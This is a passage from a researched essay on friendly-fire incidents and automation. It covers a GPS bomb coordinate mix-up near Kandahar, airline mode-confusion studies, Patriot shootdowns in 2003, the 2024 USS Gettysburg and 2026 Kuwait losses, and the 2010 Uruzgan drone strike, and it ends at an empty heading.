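A JDAM is an ordinary bomb with a tail kit that steers it to a set of coordinates. It should land within 13 metres of them if everything works, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire*. But GPS weapons do not detect or track a target (Whitney, Bradley & Brown briefing, 2006), so a JDAM cannot distinguish a cave from an American headquarters.

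The briefing also gives a formula for the weapon's accuracy. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius within which half the bombs land:

CEP = √(TLE² + GPS² + G&C²)

TLE is the target location error, the distance between the real target and the supplied coordinates. GPS is the error in satellite positioning at that time and place, and G&C is the error in the kit's steering. The specification allowed a target location error of up to 7.2 metres for a total of 13 metres, which leaves about 11 metres for the other two combined. If the supplied coordinates are 2,000 metres from the target, the total becomes 2,000.03 metres. The formula was meant for ordinary scatter rather than blunders, but when the coordinates are badly wrong, better guidance still only makes the bomb land closer to those coordinates.

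On the day of the strike, PBS's *Soldiers Killed in "Friendly Fire" Incident* (2001) quoted an admiral who said the "errant" bomb had fallen some 100 metres from the Afghan fighters. But Fox remembered it landing on top of the targeting device, about 30 feet from where he stood, which suggests it was hardly errant.

An unguided bomb aimed at the same coordinates would probably have landed further from the headquarters and might have killed fewer people, but it would still have endangered everyone there. The Christian Science Monitor reported that friendly troops should be at least a quarter of a mile from a bomb that large. The laser-guided bombs that the F-18s dropped minutes earlier are a more useful comparison. A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of laser light on the target, so whoever points the laser has to be looking at the target, or at something they believe is the target.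 A GPS bomb's only link to the target is a pair of coordinates, but it works in any weather.

Those numbers would not have looked wrong. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres, so a target two kilometres to the south has nearly the same latitude as the person observing it. Suppose, to invent an example, that the cave was at 31°49′30″ north, or 31.825 in decimal degrees, and the controller was one minute further north, at 31.842. Even if he remembered the figures he had given the F/A-18, the digits after 31 on his screen would have been different anyway, because the format had changed. If both aircraft had used the same format, he would have been more likely to notice that the position had moved by more than a mile.

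The equipment had also saved lives. On 17 November, Amerine's team and a few dozen Afghans defended the town of Tarin Kowt against a much larger Taliban convoy, destroying much of it with laser-guided bombs. A local mullah told Karzai that without the Americans the townspeople would all have died. Precise bombing is probably why such a small force survived long enough to reach Shawali Kowt. The 5 December deaths are therefore more an argument against a receiver that could replace a target's position with its user's while the screen looked much the same than an argument against precise weapons in general.

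### Studies of mode confusion in airliners

A mode is a setting that determines what a control does or what a display means. With caps lock on, the same key produces a capital letter, and someone who forgets the setting makes a kind of slip that the psychologist Donald Norman described in 1981. The coordinates on the receiver's display could likewise be those of a target or of the person holding the receiver. The instructions for this type of receiver included a warning that the displayed position was old until the receiver had collected fresh satellite data.

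Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how pilots work with cockpit automation. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), they argued that automation had changed the nature of mode errors. On a simple machine, the mode changes only when the user changes it, so the user has at least some reason to remember it. An airliner's flight computer can also change mode because the aircraft has reached a chosen altitude, or because of an instruction a pilot entered much earlier. The pilots then have to notice a change even though they did nothing just then to cause it. The battery change at Shawali Kowt falls between these cases, because the airman changed the battery himself but did not expect this to affect the coordinates.

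For *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots through a simulated flight in a Boeing 737-300. They designed the scenario using reports they had collected from pilots surprised by the automation, to test what each pilot knew about the system and whether he could keep track of it. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but gaps in their understanding appeared when something unusual happened and they had little time, as in an aborted take-off.

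For *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent* (2000), the two researchers later had 18 pilots of the more heavily automated Airbus A320 fly a full simulated flight. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also had more chances to step in too late or not at all, because the system did more on its own.

A third experiment helps explain why. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during an hour-long simulated flight. The cockpit displayed the active modes in words, but the pilots looked far more at basic readings such as speed and altitude than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes that the automation made. Sometimes they looked at the mode display without working out what it meant for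 the aircraft.

The samples were small, and the researchers chose events likely to cause errors, so the results cannot show how often mode errors occur on ordinary flights. They do suggest that training alone would not have prevented the Kandahar error. Airline pilots train extensively on their own aircraft, and these pilots still lost track of its modes.

Portable GPS receivers caused similar trouble for civilian pilots. Nendick and St. George analysed 172 questionnaires from New Zealand pilots in 1995 and found that users hit wrong keys, mixed up the digits of coordinates, and accidentally changed the mode by pressing a key twice in turbulence.

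The crash of Air Inter Flight 148 is a close parallel. On 20 January 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The pilots used the same knob and display window to set the autopilot's descent as either an angle or a vertical speed. In one mode "-3.3" meant a descent of 3.3 degrees, and in the other "-33" meant 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as steep at the aircraft's speed. French investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set an angle while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, but they could not prove it. Airbus changed the window to show vertical speed with all four digits.

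### Remedies

The most common proposal is to make the mode hard to miss, as in the Airbus change. A GPS receiver could show the words "own position" beside the coordinates. But the eye-tracking results suggest that a label would help less than designers might hope, because people under pressure read the number and skip the words.

In laboratory experiments, pilots noticed mode changes better when they did not have to look directly at the signal. In *Good Vibrations* (1999), Sklar and Sarter alerted pilots in a simulator to unexpected mode changes with a visual signal, a vibration on the skin, or both. Pilots detected more changes, and detected them faster, when they felt a vibration. *Peripheral Visual Feedback* (2001), by Nikolic and Sarter, found a similar improvement with visual signals at the edge of the pilot's view. The new signals did not disrupt the pilots' other tasks more than existing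 displays did in either experiment. This is good evidence that such signals help pilots notice a change, but pilots also have to understand it, which was the second problem in the eye-tracking study. Neither experiment tested pilots under fire.

With a safer default, the user would not have to notice that the receiver had reset to his own position. After a battery change, the receiver could show no coordinates until the user chose between his own position and a target. The existing default made sense for navigation, because most soldiers used the receiver to find out where they were, and a lost patrol that has just changed a battery wants its own position at once. The default became dangerous when a controller used the same receiver to aim bombs. A designer could keep it for navigation and require a deliberate extra step before anyone used the receiver's own position as a target. Defaults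 matter even more in a weapon that can fire without a further order, such as a Patriot missile system in automatic mode.

American forces soon bought a new receiver. The U.S. Air Force's *GPS helps warfighters track 'bad guys'* quotes an official who called it "more user-friendly," lighter and faster at finding satellites. These improvements would not necessarily prevent a receiver from displaying its own position when it starts up.

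The simplest remedy is read-back, in which one person repeats the coordinates to another. Fox recalled that the crew tried this, and that the controller confirmed the coordinates when the B-52's navigator asked. Read-back can catch a number that someone has misheard or mistyped, but here the controller read the same wrong number from the same screen, so his confirmation did not reveal the error.

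A useful check needs a second source. The controller had recorded the target's position before the battery died, so he could have compared that record with the screen. The B-52's crew could have compared the target with the position of the American headquarters, if they had received it separately. That second comparison is the strongest argument that more information would have prevented the deaths. The Americans knew their own position and could have sent it well before the strike. A navigator who saw the same coordinates listed for the target and for friendly troops would have had good reason not to drop the bomb.

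## Friendly aircraft shot down by air defences, 2003 to 2026

The controller near Kandahar had time to check his coordinates again, but the crew of a Patriot battery, the US Army's main defence against missiles and aircraft, may have less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire at an incoming object. The crew therefore relies far more on the battery's computer. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Army changed the system afterwards, but American forces lost more aircraft to friendly fire over the Red Sea in 2024 and over Kuwait in 2026.

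### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, which in 2003 was a van where two people ran the engagement. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the computer follows it as a track and classifies it, largely by how it moves. It may label the track an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. IFF should show which aircraft are friendly. The crew is supposed to add information the computer lacks, such as which friendly aircraft are due back and by what route.

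John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, but automatic mode gives them few other chances to influence what the computer does.

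Engineers took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard would have operated in a nearly empty sky during a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would have mattered little. Patriot covers lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. Hawley's early studies found its software too "brittle" (unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations) for that job, and the Army at first told units not to use automatic mode.

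In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. Analysts still dispute how many Scuds they hit, and there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came out of the war confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the known problems of automated air defence and urged the Army to be cautious, but he "got nowhere".

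### The three incidents of 2003

In the 2003 war, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense. So when the computer labelled an object an anti-radiation missile, that label could also serve as permission to fire.

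On 22 March 2003 a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado attack jet, killing both airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found that the jet's IFF transponder had failed and that the crew had followed the existing rules and had not been negligent.

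The Tornado's dead transponder explains only part of the error. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the Tornado's silence was consistent with that label because missiles do not answer IFF queries. A working transponder would have given the crew a reason to doubt the computer, and if the computer had classified the track as an aircraft, the crew would have had no claim of self-defence. This crew would probably have done better with plain radar data and no label, but a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile would have done worse that way, because it would have spent its few seconds working out what the object was.

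Aircrews, like the people in the vans, could mistake their own side for the enemy. In a separate incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on its radar. The Defense Science Board published only one sentence about this case and did not describe what the pilot saw.

The third incident, on 2 April, involved mode confusion. After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They could have switched the batteries to semi-automatic, but Hawley considers that mode too slow for ballistic missiles. Instead, crews left the computers in automatic and put the launchers on standby. Whether a battery would fire now depended on two settings:

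| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

Then the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. There was no missile; investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement at battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the director only wanted to prepare. The director either did not know or had forgotten that his batteries were in automatic mode, in which the first launcher to become ready would fire. One launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

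The airline studies had found that people most easily lose track of a mode when something other than their own latest action has set it. Here the mode was set in the batteries' vans, and the man giving the order was at headquarters. Read-back would not have helped, because the batteries heard his order correctly and carried it out. The precaution had also created the risk of an accidental launch, because while the launchers stood ready all the time, nobody had to risk causing one by giving an order during an attack.

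Accounts differ on whether the system misidentified the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board and Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, both wrote that the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Ten years later, Hawley wrote instead that the interceptor flew towards the false track and turned on its seeker, which found no missile but did find the F/A-18, "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time". If he is right, the computer never misidentified the jet, and a perfect IFF reply from it would not have removed the false track. The Board cautioned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

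An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, because it believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the crew knew it had fired at an aircraft. The board's evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, a reprimand would do little to fix an ambiguous order.

### Three shortfalls and an 18% rate

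The Defense Science Board's task force, which worked from August 2003 to June 2004, identified three shortfalls. One was that Mode IV, the encrypted form of IFF that military aircraft use, "performed very poorly". It had also failed in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Another was that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships lacked a shared picture because they did not routinely exchange and match their tracks, although people tended to assume that they did. The third was that Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

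Iraq's missile attacks in the 2003 war were light. In 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so many more friendly flights than missiles, even a very low error rate could make a substantial share of missile reports false, which is known as the base-rate problem. About 60 batteries were deployed, and the Board estimated that they could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If every battery had seen every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million observations. If the computer had mistaken one in a million of these for a missile, it would have reported two or three false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so about a fifth of its missile reports would have been wrong. Each battery saw only some of the flights, so the actual error rate was presumably higher than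 one in a million, but it could still have been tiny.

According to Hawley's 2007 report, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, two of which (18%) were fratricides. With so few engagements, the data are consistent with a long-run rate anywhere between roughly 2% and 50%, so the 18% is a poor guide to how Patriot would perform in another war. It is also a risk per engagement, whereas the risk to a pilot was about one in 20,000 per sortie. The 18% is the relevant figure for a crew deciding how far to believe the computer when it reports a missile.

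The Army Research Laboratory began its study after Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how operators could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about their "absolute trust in automation". In the summer and autumn of 2004, Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They traced the deaths to decisions the Army and its contractors had made over many years.

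1. Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what those leftover tasks were or whether people could do them.
2. Operational tests showed that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct this, and the warnings did not reach the crews' training or procedures.
3. After 1991 the air-defence branch taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust "the system without question".
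4. Training consisted largely of what the Army's inquiry called "rote drills". Crews who had mastered the routines thought they were ready for combat.
5. The Army put inexperienced people in key positions and moved them on before they became expert.

By this reasoning, the operators in 2003 showed automation bias because the Army had taught it to them. Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew turns any automated weapon into a fully automatic one, even if the rules require human control. The Army's inquiry reached a similar conclusion, that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training.

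Hawley was not neutral, since the deaths supported what he had been saying since 1992. But the Army's inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions. He also criticised his own profession. After reviewing 20 years of human-factors assessments, he found that specialists had concentrated on controls, symbols and questionnaires while operators gradually became supervisors of a machine.

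The criticism of unquestioned trust in Patriot fits the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 one. By April, commanders no longer trusted the computer to fire without a second check, so they kept the launchers on standby. The F/A-18's pilot died because this new precaution depended on everyone remembering a setting. More scepticism about Patriot's accuracy would not have helped the tactical director know which mode his batteries were in.

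### Missile defence and the isolated battery

Patriot also did the job the Army had sent it to do, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The missiles were easier targets than the Scuds of 1991 because they were slower and did not break up in flight, but commanders feared chemical warheads and wanted them destroyed at high altitude, which was harder to do.

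Nobody knows how many people those nine missiles would have killed. One hit on a crowded camp could have killed far more than three. A fair comparison therefore has to include the missiles that a slower, more manual system would have let through. Hawley accepts that defending against mass missile attacks requires a high degree of automation, but he objects to how the Army used it with so many friendly aircraft in the air.

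Defenders of richer sensing argue instead that the crews had too little information. The Defense Science Board described a battery on the battlefield as "very much alone". Its closest link, to its own battalion headquarters, was weak in some cases. The crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked equipment that might have prevented the shot, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026).

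This reply is persuasive for the Tornado. Coalition controllers knew about their own aircraft, and a track from a radar aircraft marked "friendly" would have contradicted the computer's label. The track would have had to appear on the crew's display at once, because ten seconds is too short to make inquiries. A second radar might also have saved the F/A-18 by showing nothing at the false missile's reported position, but only if someone had compared the two pictures before the launchers became ready.

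The reply also fits with the criticism of automation. Two people in a van with no other source of information have little to check the computer's answer against, and training in critical thinking gives them few extra facts. But a network also introduces errors, such as the reused track number aboard the Vincennes. When the Army later tested an improved Patriot, lost connections and wrongly matched tracks were among the conditions that led crews to shoot at friendly aircraft.

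### What the Army changed

The first change came after the F/A-18's loss, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There is often no time to ask for permission when a ballistic missile is incoming, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. It did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot covered. Hawley attributed that to luck. In 2017 the Air Force still had the authority to approve Patriot's shots.

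The Army then rewrote much of the software and tried moving the decision to fire from the van to a new fire coordination centre at the battalion's command post. The centre would bring more people and information together, much like the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. Such a center had not stopped the crew of one cruiser, the USS Vincennes, from mistakenly shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the new arrangement did address the isolation that the Defense Science Board had described.

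Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for the 2006 test of these changes. The soldiers completed their training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, fratricides and the conditions that produce them were still "all-too-frequent". The team came under heavy pressure to support releasing the software anyway and leave the problems for later. Because the crews were poorly prepared, the test could not clearly show whether the new design or the training was at fault, but it gave the Army no reason to think it had solved the problem.

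By 2017 Hawley reported some progress. The Army accepted that the computer could be wrong, had added checks on the decision to fire, and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications using cases like those of 2003. But courses were not much longer, and operators still moved on too soon to become proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

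### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Faulty IFF and the lack of a shared picture were problems for every service, and the Army's new training could not have helped a Navy cruiser. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two men in the leading jet watched a missile turn towards them and ejected just before it struck. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target, and nobody died.

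The ship's crew had identified the leading jet as a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area. The strike group did face a real threat and had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, with more drones reported in the air, according to the Navy finding quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

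Like the Vincennes, the Gettysburg carried Aegis, but this time several of the systems supporting it were failing. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports, quoting the investigation, that the ship's IFF sometimes showed out-of-date replies, failed to display replies in Mode 5, the successor to Mode IV, or did not match them to the tracks from other ships' sensors. Link 16, the data link that should have reported the positions of friendly aircraft, had dropped out repeatedly. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

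The people on watch did not know that the IFF was not working. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) quotes the investigators' phrase for this, "expectation and false belief". If the ship's equipment cannot receive or display replies, every aircraft seems not to reply, so a missing reply is no evidence that an aircraft is hostile. A crew that trusts its equipment will still take it as a sign of an enemy, whereas a crew with no IFF at all would have had to look for other evidence.

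The crew also missed other evidence. The Gettysburg directed the strike group's air defence, yet it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had no part in planning that night's strike on Yemen. When commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, its captain was surprised and called his superiors to object. Later, people aboard the cruiser thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the last two jets appeared on their displays as "unknown".

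The crew had already fired the first missile when someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it. The faulty equipment may have contributed to the first shot, but the crew were then slow to act on a correct and urgent report.

Investigators held the captain responsible and judged his decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him, but wrote that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy removed him in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little training together, a lack of cohesion, and a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully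 enough. It does not mention the IFF or the data link. Yet one Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem also affected ships other than cruisers, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. After the Vincennes shootdown, too, the public explanation stressed human error while the Navy paid to change the equipment.

There is an unusually strong case that better technology would have prevented this shootdown. The crew needed a reliable IFF reply or a friendly position over Link 16. Either would have reached the ship before the captain fired, and the crew would have had every reason to believe it. Even a warning on the display that the IFF was not working might have been enough. The captain made the decision to shoot, but the automation contributed by failing in a way that its users could not see.

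### Kuwait, March 2026

Just after 7 a.m. in Kuwait on 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters on their way to operations against Iran went down in quick succession. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

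Many people took that phrase to mean a Patriot battery, which would have made Kuwait a repeat of 2003. New Lines Magazine wrote on 5 March that the consensus favoured a Patriot, and used the case to warn about artificial intelligence in weapons. By then better evidence pointed to a fighter. The Wall Street Journal had reported, citing three people familiar with the first official accounts, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three jets. TWZ could not confirm the Journal's story but thought it was consistent with the damage visible on one of the jets.

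A video then appeared showing an F/A-18 and a burning F-15E in the same frame. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, cautioned that nobody had authenticated it but thought it genuine. He concluded that the Kuwaiti pilot had fired at close range, probably with heat-seeking Sidewinder missiles. These emit no radar signal, so the American crews may not have known they were under fire. Janes, the defence publisher, called the report of a single Kuwaiti fighter uncorroborated. Still, the sources, the damage and the video all support the fighter account, and the Patriot theory lacks comparable evidence.

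Automation seems to have played little part in the firing. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that the pilot uses switches on the controls to select the air-to-air setting and the Sidewinder. The radar then locks on to an object almost at once and points the missile at it, and a "SHOOT" cue appears when the target is within reach. The missile fires only when the pilot presses the trigger. The cue doesn't identify the aircraft, so the pilot still has to know whose it is.

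The former pilot thought that someone might fire one missile by accident, but not three: "Once, yes. Twice, no way. Thrice?" That makes mode confusion an unlikely explanation. He suggested that a controller on the ground might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft and that the pilot then saw what he expected to see, though he found even this hard to believe. If so, a false label may have passed from a radar display to a cockpit, much as "F-14" spread through the Vincennes, but no published evidence shows that this happened. No one has explained whether the F-15Es' IFF was working, and Central Command does not appear to have published a cause.

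In 1994 two American F-15 pilots visually misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq as hostile and shot them down, killing 26 people. Removing the computer from the decision would not have prevented that mistake, and it probably would not have prevented the loss of the F-15Es over Kuwait.

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Iranian forces had just launched drones and missiles at ships in the area. Slayton reported two days later that the pilot was in good condition and that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet (*F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, 2026).

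## Drone video and the strikes in Uruzgan (2010) and Kabul (2021)

The air-defence crews had seconds or minutes to decide, and many believed they were about to be attacked. People watching drone video often have hours, and most are far from danger. American forces watched three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for almost four hours in February 2010, and a white Toyota in Kabul for eight hours in August 2021. Both times they mistook civilians for enemy fighters and killed them. These strikes suggest that haste and fear are not the main reasons for killing the wrong people.

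### How drone video is shared

The geographer Derek Gregory traces the route of the video from the Predator drone over Uruzgan in *Under Afghan Skies (1)* (Geographical Imaginations), the first part of an essay based on the Army's investigation file. One crew launched the drone from Kandahar and handed control to another at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The video traveled by satellite to a base in Germany, then by cable under the Atlantic and on to Nevada. At Creech, a pilot flew the drone, a sensor operator aimed its cameras, and a mission intelligence coordinator exchanged typed messages with everyone else. Video analysts known as screeners watched the same video at Hurlburt Field in Florida, as did officers at command posts in Afghanistan.

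The order to fire was supposed to come from the ground commander, an Army captain whose Special Forces team the drone was protecting. He communicated with aircraft through an Air Force controller, who had a radio but no access to the typed chat the analysts used. The analysts could not radio the controller, so anything they noticed had to pass through the Predator crew, who chose what to read out. The crews of the two Army helicopters that fired could not see the video.

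Such long chains were not unusual. When a drone strike killed American troops in Helmand province, the people involved were spread across four locations, with an analyst in Indiana and a coordinator in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*.

At night the crew relied on an infrared camera, which shows heat. It can show how many people there are, where they go and roughly how big they are, but often not what they are carrying or whether they are women. If the sensor operator zooms in on one group, he loses sight of everything around it. Misidentification also happens in daylight. The New York Times describes a 2015 strike in Ramadi, Iraq, that was carried out after observers saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object", which a military review later found was a child, into an Islamic State position.

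### The first guess in Uruzgan

The American team landed near the village of Khod at about 3 a.m. on 21 February 2010, with 50 Afghan police and soldiers, to look for a bomb factory. Its orders did not allow the search to start until 6:15, so the men waited in the dark and listened to Taliban radio messages calling for fighters to gather. Gregory's essay *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (Geographical Imaginations, 2020) notes that an ambush had wounded five of the team's soldiers on a previous mission. The controller, who was on his last mission before going home, told the investigators that his anxiety was high.

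At 4:54 the crew of an AC-130 gunship supporting the team found vehicles five or six kilometres to the north, "full of hot spots". The controller replied that they were "bad". Nine minutes later he was fairly sure that the rules allowed a strike, because of "hostile intent" and "tactical maneuvering". He knew from the cameras only that the vehicles were heading roughly towards Khod. His other information came from the radio messages, and nothing linked those messages to the vehicles.

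He then asked the gunship to fire in front of them. Its commander was reluctant because his sensors could not show whether women or children were on board, so he asked for the Predator to take a look. At this point the video was delaying an attack. But the Predator crew did not start out neutral. Three minutes after they found the first vehicle, the controller radioed that the team needed to destroy "all these vehicles and all the people associated with them".

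The pilot had already reported "definite tactical movement". He later explained that he meant people were not moving in the random way he would expect of civilians, but almost no group with somewhere to go would move randomly. The people in the vehicles were travelling to look for work in Iran, return to university, buy spare parts, see doctors and visit relatives. Most were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had persecuted, and they drove together for safety. When a third vehicle joined the other two, observers saw this as a "grouping of forces".

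### Children, possible children and an adolescent

The analysts in Florida soon saw children. Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published on Geographical Imaginations, reconstructs the next three hours and presents the analysts' messages alongside the crew's conversation and radio calls.

| Time | Analysts' assessment | What the pilot told the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 5:36–5:38 | One child, then two, near one of the vehicles | "Two possible children" |
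| 5:40–5:41 | A man helped a child into the vehicle | "Potential use of human shields" |
| 7:10 | The vehicles are leaving the area and are too far away to be flanking | Nothing about this assessment |
| After 7:30 | 21 men, no women, two possible children | The same, then "early teens" |
| Minutes later | One adolescent | "Only one adolescent" |

The crew resisted the first reports of children. The sensor operator doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour, and the pilot complained, "Why didn't he say possible child?" Moments later the pilot added the word "possible" himself. One intelligence sergeant later maintained that the analysts had always said "possible", but the messages he read aloud to the investigators did not include the word. The idea of human shields came from what the crew took for a scuffle in the back of a truck, but they may have been looking at the child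 whom the analysts had just seen someone help.

When the controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers, the sensor operator guessed about 12 without consulting the analysts. The controller answered that a child of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous. In under two hours, the assessment had changed from two children to one potential fighter. The wounded children were between five and 14 years old, according to a passage from Andrew Cockburn's book *Kill Chain* reprinted in Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015).

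The crew treated missing evidence in the same way. When they saw no rifles, they assumed the men had hidden them in their clothes or left them in the vehicles. They called a warm spot in the back of a truck "all their guns". When the travellers stopped for the dawn prayer, the sensor operator said that this was what the Taliban did. Most other Afghans did too, so the prayer was almost no evidence either way.

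The analysts did better than the crew, but the video misled them too. They reported no women, although women were on board, and they accepted the term "adolescent". Their leader also found the prayer suspicious, because she had been taught in training that fighters pray before an attack.

### The correction that the ground commander never heard

At about 6:50 two F-15 jets flew over the area, and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The controller thought they could be either avoiding a fight or flanking, which means circling round to attack from the side. The lead analyst, in Florida, followed the vehicles on a digital map and saw that they had passed every road they could have used to flank. At 7:10 she told the crew by chat that the vehicles seemed to be leaving, and then that they were too far away to be flanking. The coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell, and nobody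 passed the analyst's view to the controller.

The pilot told the investigators that he had made "the most conservative call", meaning the safest one for the American soldiers. That was a reasonable aim for someone assigned to protect them, but he could also have protected them by reporting both possibilities and saying which one the analysts favoured.

Officers at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar had the video on a large screen all night. The captain on duty had been in the job for three weeks, and the three more senior officers were asleep. The captain who took over for the day shift noticed that the vehicles were moving away and fetched the unit's lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. Cowan asked for the distance, which a sergeant measured as 12.8 kilometres, and he saw no sign of hostile intent. He also reasoned better about the children than the crew had, saying that the picture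 was so poor that anyone the analysts could recognise as a child must be fairly young. The headquarters decided to send helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them.

A colonel at the next headquarters up, in Bagram, watched the same video and came to the opposite conclusion. He walked in, asked "Have we dropped?" and telephoned Kandahar to press for a strike, because he believed the vehicles were approaching Khod. The vehicles had started about 5.5 kilometres from the American team and were about 15 kilometres away when the helicopters attacked. An icon on the video showed their direction, but he missed it.

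The ground commander knew nothing of Kandahar's plan. He was hearing new radio messages about fighters gathering, and reports that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an attack. He thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. His team had probably switched off its satellite radio to save the batteries, so Kandahar would have had to ask the Predator crew over chat to relay a message. He said he had told Kandahar he was about to attack, but the investigators found no record of this. The day captain insisted he would have stopped the strike if he had known about it.

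The helicopter crews had even worse information. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but by the time the request reached the crews, it had become an emergency call from troops under fire. As they flew north, one of them spoke of trucks "with heavy weapons", which nobody had seen. The commander cleared them to attack at 8:43. The analysts in Florida, who believed they had corrected the mistake, were astonished to see the first vehicle explode. The crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women were present, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians*.

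### The dead, and the dispute over who was to blame

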